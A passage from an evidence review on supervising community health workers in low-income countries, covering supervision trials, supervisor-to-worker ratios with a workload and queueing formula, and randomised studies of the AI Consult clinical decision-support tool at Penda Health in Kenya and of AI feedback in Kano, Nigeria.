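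A dashboard's effect may also depend on the human contact around it. Whidden and colleagues describe a study of ASHAs in India in which those with a self-tracking app made 21.5% more visits than their peers. But visits fell over time in both groups, which the Indian researchers attributed to a cutback in ordinary supervision.

### From more visits to healthier patients

*The effect of supervision on community health workers' effectiveness with households* (Rotheram-Borus, le Roux and colleagues, 2023) tested whether closer supervision of health workers helps the households they visit. The researchers randomly divided eight clinics in a remote part of South Africa's Eastern Cape into two groups of four. Government health workers at all eight received the same month of training in home visits to pregnant women and new mothers. One group kept its ordinary supervision, which included no supervisory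 visits in the field. In the other, two experienced supervisors from a charity dropped in on home visits unannounced every two weeks and tracked each worker's visits through phone records.

Close supervision had a very large effect on attendance. Between 62% and 77% of mothers in the closely supervised areas reported home visits, depending on when the researchers asked, compared with 7% to 9% elsewhere. Most workers without close supervision seem to have made almost no visits.

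The effect on health was much smaller. The researchers had decided in advance that at least three of 13 outcomes for mothers and children had to improve significantly for the programme to count as a success. Only one did: how well mothers with HIV said they took their medicine. Eleven of the 13 differences favoured close supervision, so a small real benefit is quite possible. Among closely supervised workers' clients, 49% of mothers breastfed for six months, against 40% in the other group. Eight clinics are few for detecting such differences, and problems like depression and drinking in pregnancy were rarer than expected, which left less to improve. The supervisors also had no power to discipline anyone and had not chosen the workers.

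A later analysis of the same trial, *Relationship of perinatal outcomes to the competence and quantity of contact*, found that only two of the 13 outcomes, taking HIV medicine and obtaining the state's child grant, were associated with the number of home visits. A reminder or help with paperwork may be enough for both tasks.

Supervision had a clearer effect on health in Uganda, where the staff had a defined treatment to deliver. A trial there covered six health centres that treated malnourished children (full report in 3ie, 2019). According to ENN's *Supportive supervision to improve the quality and outcome of outpatient care*, supervision significantly improved the cure rate and the overall quality of care. When supervisors began to support community health workers as well, the proportion of children who got care rose from 38% to 62% in the supervised centres' areas, compared with a rise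 from 45% to 49% in the others. With only six centres, one unusually good or bad centre could affect the result.

*Impact of Different Levels of Supervision on the Recovery* (Charle-Cuéllar, López-Ejeda and colleagues, 2021) compared three districts in Mali that treated severely malnourished children. The cure rate was 67% in the district with no added supervision, 86% with general monthly supervision, and 81% with additional monthly supervision on nutrition. These rates are weak evidence that some supervision of community health workers is enough and more adds nothing, because the researchers did not assign the districts at random and the figures include children whom clinic staff treated. Much of the poor result in the district without added supervision came from the clinics. Community health workers there cured a larger share of children than the clinics did, although a supervisor had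 visited only one of 35 workers.

### Where drugs and staff are missing

A common objection is that supervision can't help much where the basics are missing. If a district has no zinc tablets, a child with diarrhoea will go without them however well a supervisor explains the treatment. Mali had a nationwide zinc shortage during the dashboard trial. The researchers counted diarrhoea cases not given zinc as protocol errors, so the shortage showed up as poor work by individuals.

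Some evidence directly supports the objection. A review by Bailey and colleagues, quoted by Deussom and colleagues, concluded that supportive supervision alone does not seem to improve care where the health system lacks the necessary inputs. In Kyrgyzstan, a four-day course followed by paediatricians' visits every two months for a year improved hospital care for children. But *Improving the quality of hospital care for children by supportive supervision* warns against assuming the same result where drugs, equipment or staff are seriously short. In the Eastern Cape, a government hiring freeze left the clinics six workers short, and the researchers paid for replacements so that they could continue testing supervision.

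However, supervisors can sometimes get the missing supplies. Workers in Mali valued their supervisors partly because they made sure there was enough stock. Of the 57 successful approaches that Deussom and colleagues reviewed, 25 also addressed wider problems such as access to medicines or health information. It is unclear from these programmes how much supervision contributed apart from the supplies.

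The objection seems strongest for treatment and weaker for recognising illness. Counting a child's breaths, asking about convulsions and deciding whether she must go to a clinic that night take little equipment. A supervisor can improve all three even when medicine has run out, as long as a staffed clinic can receive the child. Supervisors need to separate errors a worker could have avoided from those a shortage caused, or they will correct workers for missing supplies.

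### Software that suggests whom to visit

Supervisors can make only a few visits, so it would help to know who needs them most. Rowe and colleagues found that supervision had larger effects where performance was poor to begin with. They estimate that a group starting at 30% correct would gain roughly 4 to 9 percentage points more than one starting at 70%. Some of this difference may be chance, because groups with an unusually bad first measurement tend to improve anyway.

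*Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that could help supervisors choose whom to focus on. It scores how carefully nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, India, record their patients' data. The researchers started from 11 warning signs already used by staff at Khushi Baby, a charity that runs a digital record system there. One sign is a high share of blood pressure readings that are exactly 120/80 or 110/70. For each sign, the tool compares a nurse-midwife's monthly figure with those of all the nurse-midwives over time and converts it to a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most suspicious. The researchers did not use fixed limits because every nurse-midwife broke at least one rule every month. The tool combines the 11 numbers into one score (the square root of the sum of their squares) and predicts next month's score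 from the previous six.

In a field test, 67% of the tool's predictions matched what the charity's monitors saw when they watched the nurse-midwives at work. The researchers count another 17% as cases where the tool was right and the monitors had missed something. That 17% rests on their own reading of the disagreements, so 67% is the safer figure. The monitors' judgement was also imperfect. The charity's field team had earlier given high rankings to some nurse-midwives who were entering the same blood pressure for every patient.

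O'Donovan, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing 3429 digital supervisory interactions between Community Health Workers*, built another machine-learning tool, using supervisory exchanges in Uganda and Kenya. No trial seems to have compared the care patients get when supervisors choose their visits with such a tool with the care they get when supervisors choose without it. Karunasena and colleagues left the question of what to do about a poor score to future work.

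The Rajasthan score also measures record-keeping rather than care. It can flag a nurse-midwife who writes down a normal urine result when the camp had no private toilet and nobody took a sample, but it would miss one who measures everything carefully and then gives the wrong treatment. AI that tidies workers' notes could make the score less useful by removing warning signs such as repeated numbers and contradictions.

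## How many workers can one supervisor cover?

A supervisor's working day limits how many workers she can look after, however well she chooses whom to visit. National programmes plan for three to thirty workers per supervisor, and no trial seems to have tested which ratio is safest for patients. A programme can estimate its own limit from how many patients its workers see, how often they ask for help and how long each answer takes. If clinic workers each see 20 patients a day and escalate one in ten, one supervisor can cover about eight of them, fewer than most national programmes plan for.

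### What programmes plan and what they achieve

| Country and workers | Planned ratio | Achieved ratio | Planned contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, rural ASHAs | 1:22 | 1:22 | Not given |
| Pakistan, lady health workers | 1:25 to 1:30 | Not given | One or two visits a month to each worker |
| Liberia, community health assistants | 1:10 | About 1:10 in a 2020 case study | Supervisor in the field 80% of the time |
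| Kenya, community health promoters | 1:10 | Not given | One session a month with each worker |
| Ethiopia, health extension workers | Not given | Not given | Regular visits from health centre staff |

India's figures are the most complete. *ASHA Update 2023* (2023), from NHSRC, a technical agency of the health ministry, lists 968,371 planned posts for rural ASHAs and 43,725 for the ASHA facilitators who supervise them. In 2022–23, 923,869 ASHAs and 41,167 facilitators were in post. Both ratios are about 1:22 because the two jobs had similar vacancy rates. The National Health Mission's *National Overview* reports 943,566 rural ASHAs and 42,333 facilitators by December 2024, which is still about 1:22.

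The ratio varies widely by region. The 2024 figures show about one facilitator for every 14 ASHAs in the eight north-eastern states and one for every 25 in the 11 large states outside the government's "high focus" group. The Andaman and Nicobar Islands have 412 rural ASHAs and no facilitators; existing staff do the job instead.

Most other programmes publish their planned staffing but not how many posts are filled. Kenya assigns one community health assistant and ten promoters to each area of about 5,000 people, according to the Ministry of Health's *Community health services frequently asked questions* (2024). Liberia's targets are 5,000 workers and 500 supervisors, according to the Community Health Roadmap (2021). In Pakistan, each supervisor has 25 to 30 lady health workers and should visit each one at least twice a month, according to *Does supportive supervision intervention improve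 community health worker knowledge and practices*. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Westgate, Musoke and colleagues, 2021) gives Pakistan's figures as 25 workers and at least one visit a month. It also describes much closer supervision in Bangladesh, where one inspector is responsible for three government health assistants.

The same ratio can also provide different kinds of support, depending on who the supervisors are. Liberia's supervisors are nurses, midwives or physician assistants who get four more weeks of training for the role. Sierra Leone prefers to recruit supervisors from among its best community health workers. A peer may be better at solving everyday problems in the village, but a nurse can answer more clinical questions.

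Filling a supervisor post doesn't guarantee supervision. Westgate and colleagues found weak supervision in 15 of 29 large national programmes. In 26, health facility or district office staff did at least some of the supervising, often on top of a heavy workload. Zambia's facility heads are supposed to supervise monthly but often don't, because patients at the facility need them. South Africa appointed outreach team leaders, typically nurses, to spend 70% of their time supporting workers in the field, but a shortage of nurses pulled them into other tasks, and at least one province let their contracts lapse.

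Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, and UNICEF surveyed countries in 2024–25 for the Africa Community Health Programme, and 47 reported having a supervisory structure. Of these, 33 reported monthly supervision and 11 reported weekly supervision. Governments were describing their own systems, so the figures probably reflect planned supervision better than what actually happens.

African governments had about 1.04 million community health workers at the time of the survey and want two million. Two million workers would need 200,000 supervisors at a ratio of 1:10 and 80,000 at 1:25. Median spending on all community health services is $1.66 per person, so governments are under strong pressure to assign more workers to each supervisor.

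### No official number and no trial

The World Health Organization's 2018 guideline on community health worker programmes recommends an "appropriate supervisor–supervisee ratio allowing meaningful and regular support" (recommendation 6), but doesn't specify a number. WHO rates the certainty of the evidence for its supervision advice as very low and makes the recommendation conditional, meaning that countries should adapt it to their circumstances.

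The WHO review found 13 eligible studies, five of them randomised trials. Most showed that supervision helped in some way, but they typically did not compare different ways of supervising, so the expert panel relied partly on its own experience. The panel also said that the best arrangement depends on how complex the workers' tasks are and whether they are full-time employees or part-time volunteers. A single ratio is therefore unlikely to suit every country.

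Some trials came close to testing the ratio. The Pakistani researchers randomly assigned 66 supervisors in two districts to an intervention or a comparison group, but every supervisor kept her usual 25 to 30 workers. In the Eastern Cape trial of close supervision, each of the two added supervisors had ten workers. *Community Health Workers’ experiences of a package providing increased support and supervision* reports that those workers also received scales, thermometers, deworming medicine, vitamin A, and transport when a supervisor saw them in the field. Even if their patients had done much better, the trial could not have shown that the 1:10 ratio was the reason. Other researchers have varied how often supervisors visit, but not how many workers each supervisor has.

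*Supportive supervision for volunteers to deliver reproductive health education*, the report of another cluster randomised trial, leaves open how many workers a supervisor should have and suggests that it may depend on population density, rainfall, roads and terrain. Cost may also explain why nobody has tested different ratios. Everyone on a team shares the same ratio, so a trial has to randomise whole teams. A study with 100 workers at 1:20 would have only five teams, far too few to detect a modest difference in care. But the Pakistani trials randomised dozens of supervisors, so a comparison of 1:10 with 1:25 seems feasible.

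### Evidence from operating theatres

The largest study of a related question comes from surgery. In American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist (a doctor who keeps patients unconscious and stable during an operation) often oversees several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays in each room. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) analysed 578,815 adults who had major surgery in 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

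The study used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering. For example, covering two operations for half of the time and three for the other half would give an average of 2.5. It then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of serious complication, such as heart problems, bleeding or infection.

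| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or serious complication, adjusted for risk | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The heaviest of these workloads had about one more death or serious complication per 145 patients than the lightest. The researchers did not assign workloads at random, so part of the difference may come from other features of busy days, such as tired surgeons or a shortage of beds. But the risk rises with each increase in workload, as one would expect if stretched attention were the cause.

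Results from intensive care are less consistent. According to the summary in *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria*, a French study found that deaths per shift doubled when a doctor had more than 14 patients rather than fewer than eight, and a British study also linked higher workloads to more deaths. Studies in the United States, Australia and New Zealand found no link. The earlier studies used averaged ratios, which can hide the hours when a doctor was overloaded.

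The anaesthesia result applies only partly to frontline workers. An anaesthesiologist is responsible for every patient and can usually reach the bedside within minutes, while the supervisor of 20 village workers may be hours away and never learns about most visits. The staff an anaesthesiologist supervises also have much more training than an ASHA. The study stops at four operations, so it doesn't show what happens when one supervisor covers ten or 25 workers.

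It does support two weaker conclusions. Harm probably rises gradually with workload rather than jumping once workload passes a safe limit. The workload that matters is probably the number of cases needing attention at once, which depends on much more than how many workers a supervisor is assigned.

### A formula for the limit

Without a trial, a programme can at least check whether the supervisor's work fits into her day. Each worker's visits produce escalations to answer and cases to audit, and each worker also needs some coaching. In a day, one worker sees v patients and escalates a share e of them. If each escalation takes t minutes, the supervisor spends v × e × t minutes on that worker's questions. She audits a share a of the visits at m minutes each, which takes v × a × m minutes, and spends c minutes on coaching. Dividing her available minutes, A, by the total for one worker gives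 the largest number of workers she can cover:

N = A / [v(e·t + a·m) + c]

Suppose that she has six hours a day for this work and plans to fill only 70% of them, so that she is often free when somebody calls. That makes A = 252 minutes. Suppose also that each worker sees 20 patients a day and escalates 10% of them, that an escalation takes 10 minutes, that she audits 5% of visits at 6 minutes each, and that coaching averages 4 minutes per worker per day. Each worker then needs

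20 × (0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 6) + 4 = 20 × 1.3 + 4 = 30 minutes a day,

and N = 252 / 30 = 8.4, so she can cover eight workers. Of the 30 minutes, 20 go to escalations, 6 to audit and 4 to coaching.

These inputs are illustrative, and a programme should replace them with its own. The table changes some of them and keeps the rest at the values above.

| Situation | Minutes per worker per day | Workers per supervisor |
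|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 | 8 |
| Escalations double to 20% of visits | 50 | 5 |
| Escalations halve to 5% of visits | 20 | 12 |
| Nobody escalates anything | 10 | 25 |
| Worker sees 5 patients a day | 10.5 | 24 |
| 5 patients a day, plus 2 hours of travel a month to reach each worker | 16 | 15 |
| Worker sees 70 patients a day | 95 | 2 |

The ratios in India and Pakistan look reasonable for community workers who treat a handful of patients a day, but they don't suit a clinic. A supervisor with 25 workers who each see 20 patients a day could keep up only if none of them asked her for help. The formula also suggests that ten workers per supervisor is too many when clinic staff escalate one visit in ten, and that a nurse who treats 70 patients a day needs half of a supervisor's time.

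For remote workers with few patients, travel may take more of the supervisor's time than anything else. Two hours on the road per worker per month comes to about five and a half minutes per working day, which is more than the coaching takes in the example. In one group of studies covered by *A systematic review of the types, workload, and supervision mechanism* (Nida, Tyas and colleagues, 2024), supervisors named the large area they had to cover as their biggest challenge. A Pakistani supervisor who visits 25 to 30 workers twice a month makes 50 to 60 trips, or two to three every working day. With 252 minutes a day, she has 90 to 110 minutes for each trip, including travel, and no time left for calls or audit.

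The real escalation rate is the hardest input to estimate. Workers phoned Ethiopia's HEP Assist call centre about once every five or six working days. At 10 minutes a call, that is less than two minutes per worker per day, so one person could answer calls from more than 100 workers if she did nothing else. But that rate leaves out questions that workers should have asked but didn't. The formula can be used to calculate how many workers a supervisor has time for at a given escalation rate, but not whether they escalate the right cases.

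The calculation also measures supervision only in minutes, although WHO reports some evidence that improving the quality of supervision does more for performance than increasing its frequency alone. N is therefore an upper limit. Staying below it makes good supervision possible but doesn't guarantee it, and supervisors with more than N workers will have to skip some of the work.

### Why a busy supervisor answers slowly

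Escalations don't arrive evenly. Three workers may call within five minutes and then nobody for an hour, and the supervisor can't save up the quiet hour for the next rush. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait under simple assumptions. Suppose calls arrive at random, one supervisor takes them in order, and calls vary a lot in length around an average of t minutes (technically, their lengths follow an exponential distribution). If she is busy for a share ρ of her time, then

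average wait = t × ρ / (1 − ρ).

If each case takes 10 minutes and the supervisor is busy 70% of the time, the average wait is 10 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 23 minutes. If she is busy 90% of the time, it is 10 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 90 minutes, which is almost four times as long. The example therefore fills only 70% of her six hours. Even 23 minutes is twice as long as a typical visit with a Penda clinical officer, and a worker with a full waiting room will be tempted to decide alone.

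The estimates are rough. If every case took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The 90-minute figure also assumes a queue that never closes. If the queue started empty each morning, waits would build up during the day without reaching that average.

Coverage also depends on whether the supervisor can interrupt her other work. In the starting example with eight workers, escalations take 160 of her 360 minutes. If she can put down an audit whenever the phone rings, callers wait about 8 minutes on average. If she is on a motorbike, or watching a consultation where there is no signal, they wait longer. If escalations doubled and the programme kept all eight workers, calls would fill 320 minutes, and the average wait would rise from 8 minutes to 80 even if she gave up audit and coaching completely.

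### Sharing supervisors

A programme can shorten the wait without hiring anyone if workers call a shared group of supervisors and whoever is free answers. Calls then wait only when everybody in the group is busy. Under the same assumptions, with 10-minute cases, the average waits in minutes are:

| Supervisors sharing the calls | Each busy 70% of the time | Each busy 80% | Each busy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
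| 1 | 23 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 43 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

Five supervisors who share requests and are each busy 90% of the time answer faster than one who works alone and is busy 70% of the time, so sharing lets a programme plan fuller days for its supervisors. If each worker needs 30 minutes of supervision, five supervisors can cover 42 workers at 70% and 54 at 90%.

But the gain applies only to work that anyone in the group can do by phone. Coaching depends on a supervisor who knows the worker and has seen her examine a child. Someone on a shared call line may not know that a worker always sounds certain. It seems sensible to share calls across the group but have each worker coached by a supervisor who knows her.

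Splitting the job this way can make a ratio look better than it is. Take 100 workers with the workload in the starting example. Audit and coaching take 10 minutes per worker per day, so four supervisors can do them and the programme can report a ratio of 1:25. Calls take another 20 minutes per worker per day, which requires eight more people. The programme needs these 12 people whether or not it splits the job. When a ministry compares its ratio with another country's, it should count everyone who answers questions, including call-centre staff and the nurses whom workers phone informally.

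### How AI changes the number

AI advice changes the escalation rate in both directions. It can lower the rate by answering questions that the worker would otherwise have asked a person, such as the dose of an antibiotic for a child's weight. It can raise it by flagging visits that the worker thought were fine, or by encouraging her to take on harder patients. If a tool removes a share r of the old escalations and adds new ones in a share s of all visits, the new rate is

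e(new) = e(old) × (1 − r) + s.

Suppose the tool settles half the questions and adds none. The rate falls from 10% to 5%, and one supervisor can cover 12 workers. If its alerts also send 5% of visits to the supervisor, the rate is back at 10% and she can cover eight. If they send 10%, she can cover only six, fewer than without the tool. So a programme can't assume that AI will let each supervisor cover more workers until it has counted the alerts that reach supervisors.

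A lower escalation rate may also save less time than expected, because the tool will probably settle the easy questions and leave the supervisor with the ones that take longest. If escalations halve but each takes 15 minutes instead of 10, she can cover ten workers rather than 12. AI can also shorten each escalation, for instance by summarising the case before she picks up the phone. Cutting the time per escalation from 10 minutes to 7 raises the limit in the starting example from eight workers to ten.

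Raising N as soon as calls drop would be risky, because workers may be calling less out of automation bias, and the formula gives a higher limit whatever the reason. It would be safer to spend the saved time on more audits. If escalations fall from 10% to 5%, a supervisor who keeps her eight workers can audit about 13% of visits instead of 5% without working longer. If those audits find no more missed danger signs than before, the programme has some grounds for giving her a ninth worker.

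## What changed when frontline workers were given AI advice?

AI advice can safely ease a supervisor's load only if the advice is good and workers use it well. Three studies have tested this during real patient visits, two at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and one in Kano, Nigeria. In all three, doctors who read the workers' notes rated the AI-assisted ones higher, but no study has clearly shown that patients do better.

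### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a clinical officer's notes as she writes them. The first version, from 2024, gave feedback only when she clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically in the background.

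When an officer types a patient's complaint and moves to the next field, the record system sends everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It also sends standing instructions, which contain a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of mistakes at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. The system does this again after she fills in her clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines.

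Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the worker can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can go on. She can then change her plan, which starts a new check, or leave it unchanged. The alert goes only to her, so even a red one doesn't bring a second person into the decision.

Penda set the timing and thresholds by trial and error. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that officers could not realistically fill in, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

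The tool can catch important problems. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one Penda officer said that without the tool she would have sent home a boy who may need surgery. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Only a comparison can show how often this happens.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each of 15 clinics would have AI Consult switched on. In total, 57 clinicians had it and 49 worked without it. The study covered 39,849 visits, though the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment each from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

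From March onwards, the clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Errors in taking the history fell by 32% and errors in choosing tests by 10%. These are relative reductions; the published results imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI advice, down from about 35%, and treatment errors in about 49%, down from about 57%.

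The study's largest weakness, which audits share, is that the raters saw only the notes. An officer who had always asked about allergies, but now writes the answer down because AI Consult prompts her to, would score better without treating anyone differently. The raters also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a record contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but it is unlikely to have created a false one, because the raters didn't know which group each record came from.

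OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda. These ties are a reason to want independent confirmation, though randomising the clinicians and hiding the groups from the raters reduced the room for bias.

Patients' own reports showed no statistically significant benefit. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits.

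### The tool needed supervisors

For the first month, AI Consult seemed to do little for diagnosis or treatment. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower than among clinicians without access, and both differences could easily be chance. Penda could also see that clinicians were leaving serious alerts unresolved. It tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of any part of the record was still red. For comparison, it ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were barely changing what clinicians did.

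Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and gave feedback every week. Managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', and presented real cases where acting on an alert had improved care. They also coached clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left, when the advice came too late to be useful. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reductions of 16% and 13% come from this second period.

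Korom and colleagues conclude that active deployment was essential. That seems likely, but they didn't randomise the coaching. Penda also made the tool much faster in the first month, and clinicians got used to it with time. Still, the result resembles the dashboard trial in Mali, where supervisors discussed workers' own figures with them each month and the workers then made more home visits. If AI Consult worked because of the coaching, a programme that buys the software and cuts the supervisors may get very little benefit.

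### Did the first drafts get better?

If an AI tool teaches workers as well as correcting them, it should find fewer mistakes over time. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. It stayed between 45% and 50% among the other clinicians, for whom the tool ran without showing them its results. A change in season or in the mix of patients should have affected both groups, so the alerts, or the coaching that went with them, probably caused the fall.

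An alert early in a visit might improve what the officer writes later in the same visit, which would look like learning. To check this, the researchers counted the early history checks separately, and those were also red less often.

This evidence is limited, however, because the red ratings came from the model itself. Officers may have learned to practise better medicine, or just to write notes that don't trigger alerts, for instance by always entering the vital signs, and either would lower the rate. Some officers also seem to have learned little, since the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were getting worse again by the end of the study.

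The colours tracked treatment errors. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last check of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A worker who treats green as an all-clear would therefore be wrong about one time in three, at least by the doctors' strict standard. The colours did not help predict errors in the choice of tests, which were about equally common (29% to 33%) under all three.

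### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial with 9,691 patients at Penda from April to July 2025 to test whether patients got better. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Research staff who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

The main outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two doctors from a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

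Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have cut the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. The estimate is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

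### Why the two figures point in opposite directions

AI looks slightly worse in the raw percentages but better in the adjusted odds ratio, most likely because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with far more AI visits than others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

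If failures are more common at some clinics because patients there are sicker or live in worse conditions, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the officers do. This can reverse a result. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI cuts failures by a fifth at two clinics, from 5% to 4% at clinic A and from 1% to 0.8% at clinic B.

| | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
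|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 40 | 500 | 25 |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 8 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Both clinics | 2,000 | 48 (2.4%) | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) |

Patients in the AI group do better in each clinic but worse overall, because half of them went to the clinic with more failures, compared with a quarter of the other patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic, so it is the fairer of the two. The estimates for individual clinics also fit this explanation, since they leaned towards AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.

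The adjusted figure should be treated with caution, though, because there were only 196 failures in all, about 12 per clinic, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The trial ruled out a large benefit and a large harm, but could not distinguish a small benefit from none.

### Why the effect on patients was so small

One reason is that there were few bad outcomes to prevent. Most people who come to a primary care clinic with an infection recover within two weeks, even without the ideal treatment. The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a second opinion. Serious events were rarer still, with 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, none of which the reviewers linked to AI Consult. Comparing such events would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

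The tool also doesn't seem to have changed some of the most common decisions. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 76% in the AI group got antibiotics, against 79% in the control group. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or spot malnutrition. However, when reviewers rated 2,000 records, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient. The model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the record system, training and support.

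The trial may also have tested a weaker intervention than the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the advice, because they wanted to see what happened in routine care. In the earlier study, the first month without active coaching showed no clear gain in diagnosis or treatment.

Many officers in the control group had probably used the tool before, because the earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began in the same clinics four days later. If they kept some habits learned from the alerts, the two groups would have been more alike than if the control group had never used the tool. Officers with AI could also have passed on what they learned to control officers in the same clinics.

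Penda's existing standards are another possible explanation. Besides its regular audits, peer review and feedback, Penda had added rule-based reminders for common conditions in 2019 and 2020. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months, which Korom and colleagues credit to the reminders together with other quality work. Any staff member can also report a safety concern, and Penda's quality team reviews every report. AI Consult was therefore added to a system that already caught many mistakes, and the same tool might help more in a clinic without any of these safeguards.

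### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The figure for the older version is less reassuring. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the records reviewed.

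Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Since officers ignored only 232 alerts, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed at least part of the advice. The typical problem was probably partial compliance. For example, an officer might order the recommended test but still prescribe the antibiotic that the model had flagged.

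The panel worked from records, so it may have been too harsh. An officer may have had good reasons that she didn't write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test or refused to go to hospital. But unrecorded reasons probably don't explain all 716 cases out of 1,000. A red alert that only the officer sees seems to be a weak safeguard, even when the advice behind it is good.

### Kano: a doctor saw the same patients

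The Kano study is smaller than the Penda studies, but it measured the quality of the plans more directly. Abaluck and colleagues had 21 community health extension workers see 660 patients between January and May 2025. The doctor who then treated each patient compared the worker's plans from before and after the AI feedback, without knowing which was which. For the first month, the doctors always saw the unassisted plan first because of a software error, so the analysis of their ratings covers only the patients seen after the researchers fixed the error.

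The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the workers' first drafts. About four in ten drafts lacked a diagnosis, a medicine or an instruction that the patient needed. AI feedback led workers to change the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%.

These changes made little difference to the doctors' ratings. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share that lacked needed instructions fell by 2.2 points. Diagnoses were no better, and the share of plans with any error barely changed. The number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. AI may have reduced the share of the most harmful plans by about one percentage point, but the result was only borderline significant.

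As a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not the worker had asked for a test. In the revised plans, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, a useful saving in the dry season, when malaria is rare. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. Since a test costs about 50 US cents, the extra ones may still have been worth it, but the model was not good at picking out the patients who needed them.

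Workers can misapply good advice, as happened with one patient who did have malaria. The model advised the worker to confirm a positive malaria test before giving the drug, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

The workers knew that researchers were watching, which may have improved their first drafts. But their plans never affected the patient, so they had less reason to think hard about each AI suggestion than an officer who has to sign a prescription.

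### Which suggestions did workers follow?

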